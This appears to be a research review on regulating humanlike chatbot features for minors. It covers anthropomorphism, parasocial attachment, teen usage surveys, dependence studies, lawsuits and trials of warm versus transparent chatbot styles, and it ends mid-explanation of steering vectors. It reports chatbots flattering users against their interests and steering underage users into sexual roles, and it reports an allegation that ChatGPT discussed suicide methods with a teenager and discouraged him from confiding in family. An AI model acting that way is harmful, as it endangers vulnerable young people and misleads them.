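# Regulating humanlike features in chatbots: the evidence on adolescents

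## Humanlike features, anthropomorphism and attachment

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Companies can give a chatbot a name, a voice, a warm manner and a memory of earlier conversations, and can have it claim to have feelings. These humanlike features are design choices that make the program seem like a person. They are most prominent in AI companions, chatbots that people use more for an ongoing social relationship than for tasks. A teenager who opens a companion app chats with a character that has a name and usually a face. The character continues yesterday's conversation, asks how the maths test went, and may say "I care about you."

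Lawmakers have started to decide which of these features companies may offer to people under 18; New York's law of 28 October 2026 lists twelve categories. Legislatures have two main tools. They can forbid particular features for minors but leave the chatbot available (a feature-level ban), or they can keep minors off the service or some version of it (age gating). A feature-level ban makes sense only if some features do more harm than others and the more harmful ones can be identified. That requires evidence on how each feature affects teenagers, but most of the randomised trials so far enrolled adults.

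### Five groups of features

Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, count first-person pronouns, phrases such as "I understand", emotional language, names, voices, avatars and emojis among the cues that can make a chatbot seem human. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, drew on consultations with AI companies and specialists in child development, and adds talk of friendship and loyalty, invented life stories, and approval that takes the place of honest feedback. For someone writing rules, all this sorts into five groups:

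- Warm or flattering language, from ordinary sympathy to sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.
- Names, faces, voices and pronouns, including the word "I" and any made-up biography.
- Claimed feelings, such as "I'm sad" or "I missed you", along with claims to have wishes or bodily sensations.
- Memory, meaning details from earlier conversations that reappear in later ones.
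- Appeals to keep talking, such as a plea when the user says goodbye or a suggestion that nobody else understands them so well.

A single message can combine most of these features. A chatbot that says "I missed you yesterday, don't go yet" is being warm, claiming a feeling, implying a memory and asking the user to stay. This overlap makes it harder for legislators to draft a list of features. It also complicates experiments, because a trial that turns on three features together cannot show which one had an effect.

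Humanlike features can be separated from the advice, though. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a workshop where industry staff and child specialists wrote pairs of answers to a teenager who had fought with a jealous best friend. Both answers in a pair were meant to give the same practical advice. The plain version suggested some words to try and a trusted adult to talk to. The other opened with sympathy and an invented memory of the same trouble "at your age". This was a thought experiment and did not measure how teenagers reacted, but it suggests that a company could remove the humanlike style and keep the advice.

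### Why people respond socially to machines

Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish this interpretation by the user from anthropomorphic design, which is a property of the product. A law can regulate only the product, so how much it achieves depends on how strongly the design shapes the user's interpretation. There are reasons to think that much of that interpretation comes from users themselves.

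The oldest example is the ELIZA effect. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding and empathy based on quite superficial verbal cues. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass's group at Stanford tested this sort of response in experiments. In the best-known one, people used a computer and then rated its performance. Those who answered on the same machine gave kinder ratings than those who answered on a different machine across the room or on paper, in effect being polite to the computer. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported that even people experienced with computers applied such social rules, for example treating praise from a third party as more valid than self-praise. *Talking body*, a later paper on voices and bodies in artificial agents, collects related findings that people rated a computer more highly when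 the experimenters had labelled it a teammate and preferred computers that flattered them.

This effect is less well established than its fame suggests. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may be specific to new technology and wear off over time. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) acknowledges the failed replication but still predicts the effect with today's chatbots, because they are new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer. Teenagers who grow up with chatbots may provide a test of this prediction. Klein's (2025) meta-analysis of experiments on text chatbots in general, as summarised by Ferrario and colleagues, found that humanlike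 cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, such as rapport and trust, and that the size of the effect varied with the kind of cue and the task.

*On seeing human* (Epley and colleagues, 2007) proposes three factors to explain why some people anthropomorphise more than others. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit. Fluent first-person conversation makes it seem to fit very readily. The second is the wish to understand and predict what a thing will do, since "it's annoyed with me" is an easier explanation than one about software. The third is the desire for social contact, which predicts that people who lack connection to other humans will anthropomorphise more. This prediction matters most for regulation.

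A fair amount of evidence supports that prediction. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 paper on robots, cites a study in which people who felt disconnected from others ascribed more supportive traits, such as thoughtfulness, to pets. In another, experimenters made participants feel lonely, and those participants reported more belief in agents such as God or angels. But "unmet social need" can mean feeling lonely or having few contacts, and feeling lonely seems to matter more. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* includes an analysis of 217 adults in which lonelier people anthropomorphised more in the present (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, so a person one standard deviation lonelier scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher). Yet people with more social ties also scored higher on anthropomorphism overall,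 with a coefficient of 0.29, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a survey of 666 users in China, found that people who saw their AI companion as more human also reported more emotional dependence. In the full sample, this link was stronger among lonelier users, but that pattern did not appear among users of dedicated companion and character platforms. This is surprising, and it makes loneliness an unreliable basis for predicting who is at risk on the products that worry legislators.

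### Parasocial attachment and the dispute over the word

In 1956 Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl tried to explain why television and radio audiences felt they knew the people on air. They called the experience parasocial interaction and described it as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". A viewer may feel addressed, but nothing the viewer does changes the programme. When the feeling becomes a bond that outlasts the broadcast, researchers call it a parasocial relationship. Horton and Wohl thought isolated people might use such a relationship to make up for company they lack, which is close to the later claim about unmet social need, but they also thought the appeal extended to most of the audience.

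Researchers and politicians now routinely apply the word "parasocial" to chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes the obvious difficulty that a chatbot can talk back. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that the term is wrong for chatbots. Banks tests it against each of Horton and Wohl's criteria and argues that the exchange has two parties, each message depends on the one before, the user steers the conversation as much as the system does, and many systems adapt to the user over time. Banks also anticipates the objection that the machine only simulates reciprocity, and replies that reciprocity requires only exchanges in which each side's move depends on the other's. Banks adds that people project inner lives onto dogs without anyone calling those relationships parasocial.

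That argument depends mostly on the definition of reciprocity, which Banks concedes is minimal, and which a chess program satisfies. People who call companion relationships parasocial usually mean that nobody on the other side feels anything, and we can't use a definition that leaves out feeling to settle whether feeling matters. The dog comparison is also weaker than it looks, since a dog plainly wants things from its owner. Banks seems right on the narrower point that research on television can't show what answering and remembering add, because it measured bonds with figures who could not answer.

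*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) offers a more practical description. It studies Reddit posts about companion chatbots and splits the sense of being in a two-way relationship into three parts: replies that respond to what the user just wrote, continuity between conversations, and the impression that somebody is there. None of these requires the system to feel anything. The split is useful for thinking about bans, because a rule against memory weakens continuity and a rule against claimed feelings weakens the impression that somebody is there, but no rule can remove responsiveness, since a chatbot has to respond to what the user writes. Parasocial attachment, by a definition both camps could probably accept, is a felt bond with a figure that cannot return it as a person would.

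### From liking to harm

Researchers who study how people relate to chatbots measure several different things and ask about them in different ways. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating every warm feeling toward a chatbot as a step toward harm.

| What is measured | What it means | Typical question or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The user enjoys the conversation | "I would like to chat with it again" |
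| Trust | The user believes what it tells them | "I can count on its advice", or whether the user follows the advice |
| Closeness | The relationship feels intimate | Choosing between pairs of circles that overlap more or less |
| Attachment | A lasting bond, with distress at losing it | "I would miss it if it were gone" |
| Reliance | The user turns to it regularly for help or comfort | How often, and for what, the user goes to it first |
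| Emotional dependence | Reliance for comfort that is hard to stop and crowds out other support or activities | "I have tried to cut down and failed"; "I see friends less because of it" |
| Harm | The user's life goes worse | Sleep, school results, symptoms of depression, self-harm |

A result on one row does not establish a result on another. A teenager can like a chatbot and distrust it, or rely on it nightly through a bad month and then stop. The rows don't always follow in order either, because a person can be unable to give up a companion they no longer enjoy. Namvarpour and colleagues point to earlier work on internet use that distinguishes problematic use from frequent use by looking for bad consequences, loss of control and the displacement of things the person values. Hours of use alone would not be enough to classify use as problematic by those criteria.

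The same feature can also affect a good outcome and a bad one at the same time. In the Chinese survey, people who saw their companion as more human reported more dependence on it, but also said it met more of their basic psychological needs. A study that measured only one of these outcomes would have made the feature look purely harmful or purely helpful.

### Why adolescence may matter

Neugnot-Cerioli gives developmental reasons for treating teenagers differently. The brain systems that respond to reward and emotion tend to mature before those that support impulse control and planning. Adolescents can reason well in neutral conditions, but they seem more prone to risky choices when social feedback or an immediate reward is involved. They are also turning from their parents toward their peers and working out who they are, so approval and rejection are especially important to them.

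On this account, when a friend reacts badly to a joke, the mismatch between the reaction a teenager expected and the one they got prompts them to change their behaviour. A companion chatbot that always approves doesn't create this mismatch, so heavy use could mean less practice at repairing a quarrel or revising an opinion. The same sensitivity to feedback could also make teenagers benefit more than adults from a well-designed tool, such as one that lets an anxious fifteen-year-old rehearse a hard conversation.

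Teenagers' judgement about artificial minds is a further concern, though few of them mistake a chatbot for a person. According to Neugnot-Cerioli, many know that it isn't a person but still feel as if it is someone. Freire and colleagues likewise argue that people who know they are talking to a computer may still respond as if it had a mind, which casts some doubt on how much a reminder that "this is an AI" can do alone. These are all reasons to expect larger effects in adolescents than in adults, but they are not measurements of those effects, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that findings on adults do not automatically apply to adolescents.

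### What each kind of study can establish

A case report describes one person in detail, often after something has gone badly wrong. It can show that an outcome is possible and suggest how it came about, but it cannot show how common the outcome is or what would have happened without the chatbot. Large collections of personal accounts have a similar limit. Namvarpour and colleagues drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts, but their search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or impairment, so the share of troubled users in that collection cannot be used to estimate the share among teenagers. The researchers also used a language model to identify, from the text, posters who were probably aged 13 to 17. They report an accuracy of about 91% in a test on 1,000 posts, but they did not verify the posters' actual ages.

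Surveys can estimate how common something is, if the sample resembles the population, and can show which things go together, but not which came first. Seeing a companion chatbot as human may lead to dependence, or people who already depend on one may come to see it as human. Longitudinal studies help establish the order of events by questioning the same people repeatedly. They don't rule out a third cause, such as a parents' divorce that makes a teenager both lonelier and more likely to download a companion.

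In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to different versions of a chatbot, so later differences between the groups beyond what chance would produce come from the version. Neugnot-Cerioli cites one by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which four weeks of more relational replies led to growing signs of attachment in adults. In another trial that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, by Fang and colleagues (2025), people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent. Because participants largely chose how long to talk, that finding is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised.

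Trials are also poor at detecting rare, serious harms. If a feature caused one serious injury per 10,000 users over the length of a study, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of recording none. Trials of a feature don't measure the effect of banning it, because they compare people who have the feature with people who don't, whereas teenagers under a ban could still find it on another service.

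## What studies of adolescents show about benefit and harm

### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

Most American teenagers use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in September and October 2025, found that 57% had used a chatbot to look for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for entertainment. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Courthouse News reports that the survey included 1,458 teenagers, of whom 64% used chatbots and about 30% did so daily.

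The best-known figure on AI companions is higher than any of these. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed 1,060 teenagers of the same ages for Common Sense Media, a US watchdog group that recommends nobody under 18 use companions. They found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day.

The 72% figure depends on a very broad definition of companions. Respondents read that companions are "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", such as Character.AI and Replika, and that ChatGPT or Claude could also count if someone used it as a companion. The sample activities included chatting about your day and getting another view on a tough situation. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend could reasonably have answered yes. Robb told Education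 Week (2025) that some respondents might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, but he thought "a lot of kids" were probably using companions.

A third of all the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey reported using AI companions socially. The most common social use was conversation practice (18%), followed by emotional support and role-play (12% each), treating the companion as a friend (9%) and romantic or flirtatious interaction (8%). Almost half (46%) regarded companions as a tool or program.

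A newer national survey also covers younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, rising to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Among children who used any kind of AI, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites another national survey, by the Rithm Project, with a figure between Pew's and this one.

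| Survey | Who answered | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | Ages 13 to 17 | Emotional or mental health support from a companion | 12% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | Ages 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Rithm Project, cited by Hopelab | US teenagers | Personal and relational support | 18% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | Ages 9 to 17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, about 32% of all children |

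Some of the difference between surveys probably comes from wording, since discussing a personal problem is a broader category than seeking emotional support. Some may reflect real growth in use, but the two effects can't be separated because the surveys used different questions and age groups. When the 2026 survey asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings, only 5% chose a chatbot, compared with 56% who chose a trusted adult and 32% who chose a friend. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot.

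British figures suggest a similar concentration among children who are already having a hard time. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a survey by Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that using a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help, the figure was 50%. *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, Gill's review of companions and boys' development, reports that a quarter of vulnerable children would rather talk to AI than to a real person, compared with 12% of other children. Simple comparisons of users with non-users are therefore hard to interpret, because the two groups probably differed before any chatbot use.

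### Comfort, disclosure and rehearsal

ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* describes a *JAMA Pediatrics* study in which 19.1% of young people had sought emotional or psychological advice from chatbots, and almost 92% of those considered the advice helpful. They may have felt helped without getting better, and they might also have felt helped by a diary.

Nearly two-thirds in that study had not told anyone, including parents and friends, that they used a chatbot. This could be a sign of benefit, because they may have told the chatbot worries they would otherwise have kept private. Namvarpour and colleagues collected Reddit posts that include such accounts. One user could say things to the chatbot because no real person was there to judge. Another found it easier to describe panic through role-play than to explain it to someone directly.

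Talking to AI may also be a sign of avoidance. Ha and colleagues use the term "relational displacement" for adolescents talking to AI in place of other people (ASU News, *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, 2026). They argue that teenagers who avoid difficult discussions with friends, family or partners may miss chances to build skills that protect them against depression, anxiety and loneliness.

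Whether confiding in a chatbot helps or harms a teenager depends mainly on what the teenager would have done without it. One who would have told a friend loses some practice at confiding in people and perhaps some closeness, while one who would have told nobody loses very little and may gain a good deal. Robb and Mann found that 33% of companion users had at some point taken an important matter to a companion instead of a person, about half of them only once or twice. They did not establish whom those users would otherwise have talked to, if anyone. They did find that 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions and 6% spent more time with companions, so replacing friends entirely looks uncommon.

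The benefit with the most specific evidence is practising social skills. Among companion users, 39% told Robb and Mann that they had used in real life a social skill they had practised with a companion. Girls reported this more often than boys (45% vs. 34%). The most common skills were starting conversations (18%), giving advice (14%) and expressing emotions (13%).

That 39%, however, can't show how often practice works. Another 60% said they did not use companions to practise social skills, so practically everyone who practised also reported using a skill in real life. The published list of answers has no option for practising a skill and then not using it. The figure does show that many teenagers believe they have carried skills over from companions to real life.

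Individual accounts show more clearly what successful rehearsal might look like. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one user tried out different pronouns in a chat and found it less awkward than trying them with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Chatbots let these users experiment with little risk in matters where a teenager may fear being judged. But these accounts come from people who chose to post, and someone whose rehearsed speech went badly may have been less likely to write about it.

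A chatbot can also direct a child to human help. Among children in the 2026 Common Sense Media survey who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. Among those who were also lonely at least sometimes, the figure was 48%. Chatbots could do better, although not every child who talks about a bad day needs a referral.

Gill argues that the possible benefits and the risks both fall on boys who are isolated, neurodivergent or distressed. Some autistic boys and boys with ADHD use companions to rehearse encounters that make them anxious. Human support is also scarce: American schools average 376 students per counsellor, against a recommended 250. Gill nevertheless calls the evidence weak. Convincing evidence of benefit would require comparing teenagers who had a companion with similar teenagers who did not. The surveys here don't make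 that comparison, so they can't establish either benefit or harm.

### What teenagers write about dependence

In the 2026 survey, 20% of children who used AI said it would be somewhat or very hard to go without it for a month, including only 4% who said "very hard". Among daily users, 42% expected it to be hard. The question covered every kind of AI, so the 20% includes children who would miss help with essays as well as those who would miss a chatbot they see as a friend. The survey therefore roughly measures how many children feel they rely on AI, but it doesn't show how many are emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot.

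Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) at Drexel University looked for emotional dependence more directly in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, a study of what teenagers wrote on Reddit, a pseudonymous discussion site. They collected posts from the Character.AI forum between January 2023 and April 2025, searching for words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "unhealthy". Removing duplicates and deleted material left 5,535 posts. They then used a language model to select posts whose writers stated or strongly implied that they were 13 to 17, and checked the selection by hand, which left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

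One researcher then coded the posts against six signs of behavioural addiction, a scheme that psychologists have applied to gaming and social media:

- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and routines.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to feel better.
- Tolerance: the person needs more of it over time.
- Withdrawal: stopping brings distress.
- Conflict: it clashes with other activities, with other people or with the person's own wishes.
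- Relapse: the person quits and then goes back.

All six appeared in the posts. Teenagers wrote about skipping meals and classes, losing sleep, dropping hobbies and ignoring the friend who had introduced them to the app. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Another kept deleting the app and reinstalling it whenever their mood dropped.

The counts are lower than the abstract might suggest. The most common code, frustration with their own use, appeared in 18.9% of posts. Attachment to bots appeared in 13.5%, and putting Character.AI ahead of everything else in 12.6%. Relapse appeared in 4.7% and a reported increase in use in 1.6% (five posts). A short post won't mention everything its writer has experienced, so these percentages are not rates of symptoms. But the researchers had searched for the language of addiction, so the signs of addiction they found can't show how common it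 is among users.

Some of the codes also define symptoms of addiction loosely. The most common withdrawal code, applied to 6.9% of posts, covers being upset or frustrated by updates to the site. Some of those teenagers were grieving for a character they had talked to for months, but people also complain when a company spoils a product they like. Only 1.6% of posts described thinking about Character.AI after quitting, which is closer to the usual meaning of withdrawal. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that the addiction scheme may oversimplify what these teenagers felt.

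The posts about leaving are perhaps the most useful for policy. Some teenagers cut down once they had made friends, started a job or begun dating (5.7% of posts). Others cut down because new filters had made the conversations dull (5.4%), and one quit when the filters blocked even hugs. Six posts described trying similar sites instead. These numbers are small, but they suggest that when a company restricts its chatbot, some teenagers leave and others look for a replacement. All the posts were written before Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for minors in November 2025.

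The larger Drexel study searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. Keyword scoring narrowed these to 9,884 candidates, and a language model classified 6,511 of those as likely written by a teenager. A model then extracted 17,053 word-for-word quotations from 3,523 authors, and software grouped quotations with similar meanings. The researchers reviewed the groups by hand and settled on 53 topics under seven themes.

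In a test of the age classifier, about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenage had the same label in the reference set, so by that standard the sample should include few adults. But the classifier missed about a quarter of the posts that should have qualified. More importantly, it treated mentions of school, teachers, exams and parents as evidence of age, so it was more likely to miss a teenager who wrote only about a character than one who wrote about failing a class because of it. That could make trouble at school look more typical than it is. The instructions for extracting quotations also prioritized dependence, distress and the replacement of human support.

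Subject to those limits, the study found quotations about AI as an always-available source of comfort in 1,553 posts and quotations about the moral, social or academic harms of dependence in 1,730. One post could count toward both. Comfort and harm often occur together, and a teenager who says the chatbot helped them through a bad winter may also say that they can't stop using it.

The larger study also reported harms that have little to do with dependence. One theme, covering 801 posts, was chatbots pushing conversations toward romantic, sexual or stereotyped roles. One user set up a character as a parent, but it kept making the relationship sexual. Another told the bot they were underage, but it continued to use sexual language. A legislature could ban this conduct without first determining whether warm language causes attachment.

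A study of adults suggests that signs of dependence on a chatbot can be much more common than harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. At least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%, so counting every such behaviour as harm would have overstated the observable harm about sixfold. Transcripts will miss harms that users never mention, and teenagers may differ from adults.

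### Whether distress comes before or after

Children who use AI more are lonelier on average. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness lower, at 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI. According to the report, a single survey can't show whether the AI use came before or after the loneliness and lower happiness.

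*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, which examined adolescents at a single point in time, has the same limitation. The researchers also adapted their questionnaire from one about dependence on other people, and they regard the evidence for the new version as preliminary.

The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* calls longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited". It describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later.

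Studies like this usually rely on a cross-lagged model. In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

- Later dependence = *a* × earlier dependence + *b* × earlier distress + error
- Later distress = *c* × earlier distress + *d* × earlier dependence + error

The terms *a* and *c* account for people's tendency to stay roughly as they were. The Chinese study found that distress predicted a change in dependence (*b*), but it did not find that dependence predicted a change in distress (*d*). *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* adds that two motives, escape from problems and the wish for social contact, helped to explain the link between distress and dependence. On this account, unhappy teenagers turn to AI for relief or company, and those who use it that way come to depend on it.

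If that is right, some of the loneliness among heavy users came before the heavy use. But the result doesn't show that companion chatbots are harmless. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review, lists entertainment and practical use among the motives that the Chinese study tested, which suggests that the study measured dependence on AI quite broadly. An average across homework help and companionship could hide harm from companionship alone. A third factor, such as trouble at home, could also explain the link.

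Longitudinal studies outside that adolescent sample have found mixed results. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the significant link was in the opposite direction, with people who felt less connected later using chatbots more.

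*Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied a product closer to those that worry legislators. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the paper attributes to less interaction with people. That fits the displacement argument. But 63% of the original participants did not return, and people who had lost interest in the app may well have been less likely to answer a second survey about it.

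None of these longitudinal studies isolates the effect of a single feature, such as a voice, a claimed feeling or a good memory, because the researchers observed people using whatever chatbots they liked. That would take a trial that gives adolescents different versions of a chatbot and follows them for weeks or months. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a trial like this with 981 adults in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. They detected no significant effects of those assignments on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

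In at least one relevant experiment, *I am here for you* (2025), 284 adolescents and their parents judged different chatbot styles. The experiment provides evidence about the appeal of those styles, but not about the effects of months of use.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Two deaths have shaped the public argument more than any of these studies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued the company behind Character.AI after he died by suicide. According to Nguyen and colleagues, she claimed that he had formed a deep bond with one of the app's characters, increasingly withdrawn from life offline and come to regard the chatbot as a romantic partner. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so there was no trial to test whether the chatbot caused his death.

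The other case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns a general-purpose assistant. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed it in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults with its chatbot. These are also allegations, and a consumer protection case may depend as much on what a company told the public as on how its product affected anyone's health.

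Cases like Setzer's and Raine's are evidence that chatbot use may lead to serious harm. In the reported sequence, a distressed teenager confides in a chatbot, pulls away from other people and gets replies that fail to interrupt the crisis or make it worse. This sequence is specific enough to investigate, and a company that sees it in its own logs has good reason to intervene without waiting for a randomised trial.

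But the cases can't show how often this happens. Millions of teenagers use chatbots, and some of them would die by suicide in any year even if chatbots had no effect. To estimate the added risk, researchers would need to compare rates of death or self-harm among similar teenagers with different levels of use. They would also need to count the teenagers whom a chatbot steered toward help, whose cases rarely reach a court.

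The cases also don't show which feature was responsible. The Setzer complaint describes a product that combined a named character, a romantic role and a relationship that continued over time. The Raine complaint concerns a product that was not centred on a romantic character, and much of it is about what the chatbot said about suicide. Banning chatbots from claiming to have feelings might have changed the conversations in the Setzer case, but it would not by itself have stopped a chatbot from giving a teenager dangerous information.

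## Warm and flattering language

Warm language is one of the few humanlike features that researchers have tested on adolescents in an experiment, which took about fifteen minutes. Longer trials on adults are still useful because some of them separate warmth from flattery, and the two appear to have different effects.

### Two replies to an ignored student

Kim and colleagues, in *I am here for you*, asked 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two chatbot conversations of under 180 words each. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and by the end decides to say something about it the next day. In the relational style, the chatbot talks like a best friend. It says it hates what happened, that it cares and is always there to listen, and ends with "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the transparent style,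 the chatbot is kind but more reserved. It mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings, never uses the word "I", and talks about what many students feel and what research shows about teamwork.

Most adolescents (66.8%) preferred the relational, best-friend style, while 13.8% preferred the transparent style and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents, who were choosing for their child, were more cautious. Of them, 53.4% chose the relational style, 28.8% chose the transparent style, and 17.8% liked both equally. These percentages leave out anyone who was unsure or wanted neither chatbot, as 27 adolescents did. With everyone counted, about 60% of adolescents and half of parents chose the relational style.

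The wording of the questionnaire may partly explain the gap between adolescents and parents. Adolescents chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", but the parents' form described one as a friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the other as an honest "helper". Calling one chatbot honest may well have made parents doubt the other's honesty. Even so, half of the parents chose the "best-friend" chatbot.

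The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 after reading its conversation:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likable | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.61 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 (not significant) |

The two chatbot styles differed most in emotional closeness. Chatbot designers have taken more interest in helpfulness, because Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful. If so, a company could drop the best-friend style without making its chatbot less useful.

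These results don't establish that the two styles are equally helpful, and adolescents may have found the relational chatbot slightly more helpful. The difference in helpfulness wasn't significant, but it was larger than the difference in trust, which was. The result also changed when the researchers reran the analysis with one extra variable at a time. The relational chatbot came out as significantly more helpful when they added use of companion apps or a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, but not when they added how often the adolescent used ChatGPT.

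The conversations differ in more than the chatbot's manner. The student in the relational version had an "awful" day and felt unimportant, while the student in the transparent version had a day that "wasn't good". The transparent chatbot also gives more specific advice and offers an innocent explanation for the classmates' behaviour.

### Which adolescents preferred the warm chatbot

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had somewhat worse relationships and more anxiety. Kim and colleagues used scales on which a reference population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Parents' ratings of family relationships averaged 46.6 for adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot and 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. Adolescents rated their own anxiety and stress. Anxiety averaged 51.3 in the relational group and 44.9 in the transparent group, and stress averaged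 55.8 and 51.6. Friendships were worse in the relational group only when compared with adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Parents' reports of depressive symptoms showed no significant link to chatbot preference.

The paper describes the adolescents who preferred the relational style as socially and emotionally vulnerable, but their averages look milder than that. Their average anxiety score of 51.3 is ordinary. The group that preferred the transparent chatbot was more unusual, with only about 35 people who were, on average, less anxious than most adolescents. Two-thirds of the sample preferred the relational style, and a group that large can hardly be far from average. Children in trouble may well like warm chatbots more, but it would be a mistake to assume that the typical adolescent who prefers one is in trouble.

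Preferring a chatbot is also different from being attached to it. The adolescents read about how a chatbot treated an imaginary student but never talked to it. The study measured trust, closeness and helpfulness with one question each, so a few adolescents who understood "emotionally close to me" in an unexpected way could shift the closeness result.

The experiment's most awkward limit for anyone drafting a rule is that it changed several cues at once. The relational chatbot used the first person, offered sympathy and praise, claimed to care and promised to be available forever, while the transparent one added a disclaimer. Adolescents may have liked the sympathy or the promise, or just disliked the disclaimer. We can't tell from this experiment whether they would mind if a company kept "that sounds really frustrating" but dropped "I care".

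### Setting a dose of warmth

The evidence on what warmth does over weeks of real conversation comes from adults. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 3,534 adults in the UK. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

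The researchers controlled how much the chatbot's replies were aimed at forming a bond with the user, which they call relationship-seeking. It covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They used a steering vector rather than written instructions such as "be very friendly", because users can persuade a chatbot to ignore its instructions and because it is hard to write five instructions that differ by equal steps.

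A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond roughly to traits of the reply. To find the direction for relationship-seeking, Kirk and colleagues built about 16,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They then trained a list of numbers, *v*, with a simple goal. Adding *v* to the activations at one layer should make the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, and subtracting *v* should do the reverse. Once they had *v*, they could set the dose with a multiplier, λ:

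steered activations = original activations + λ × *v*

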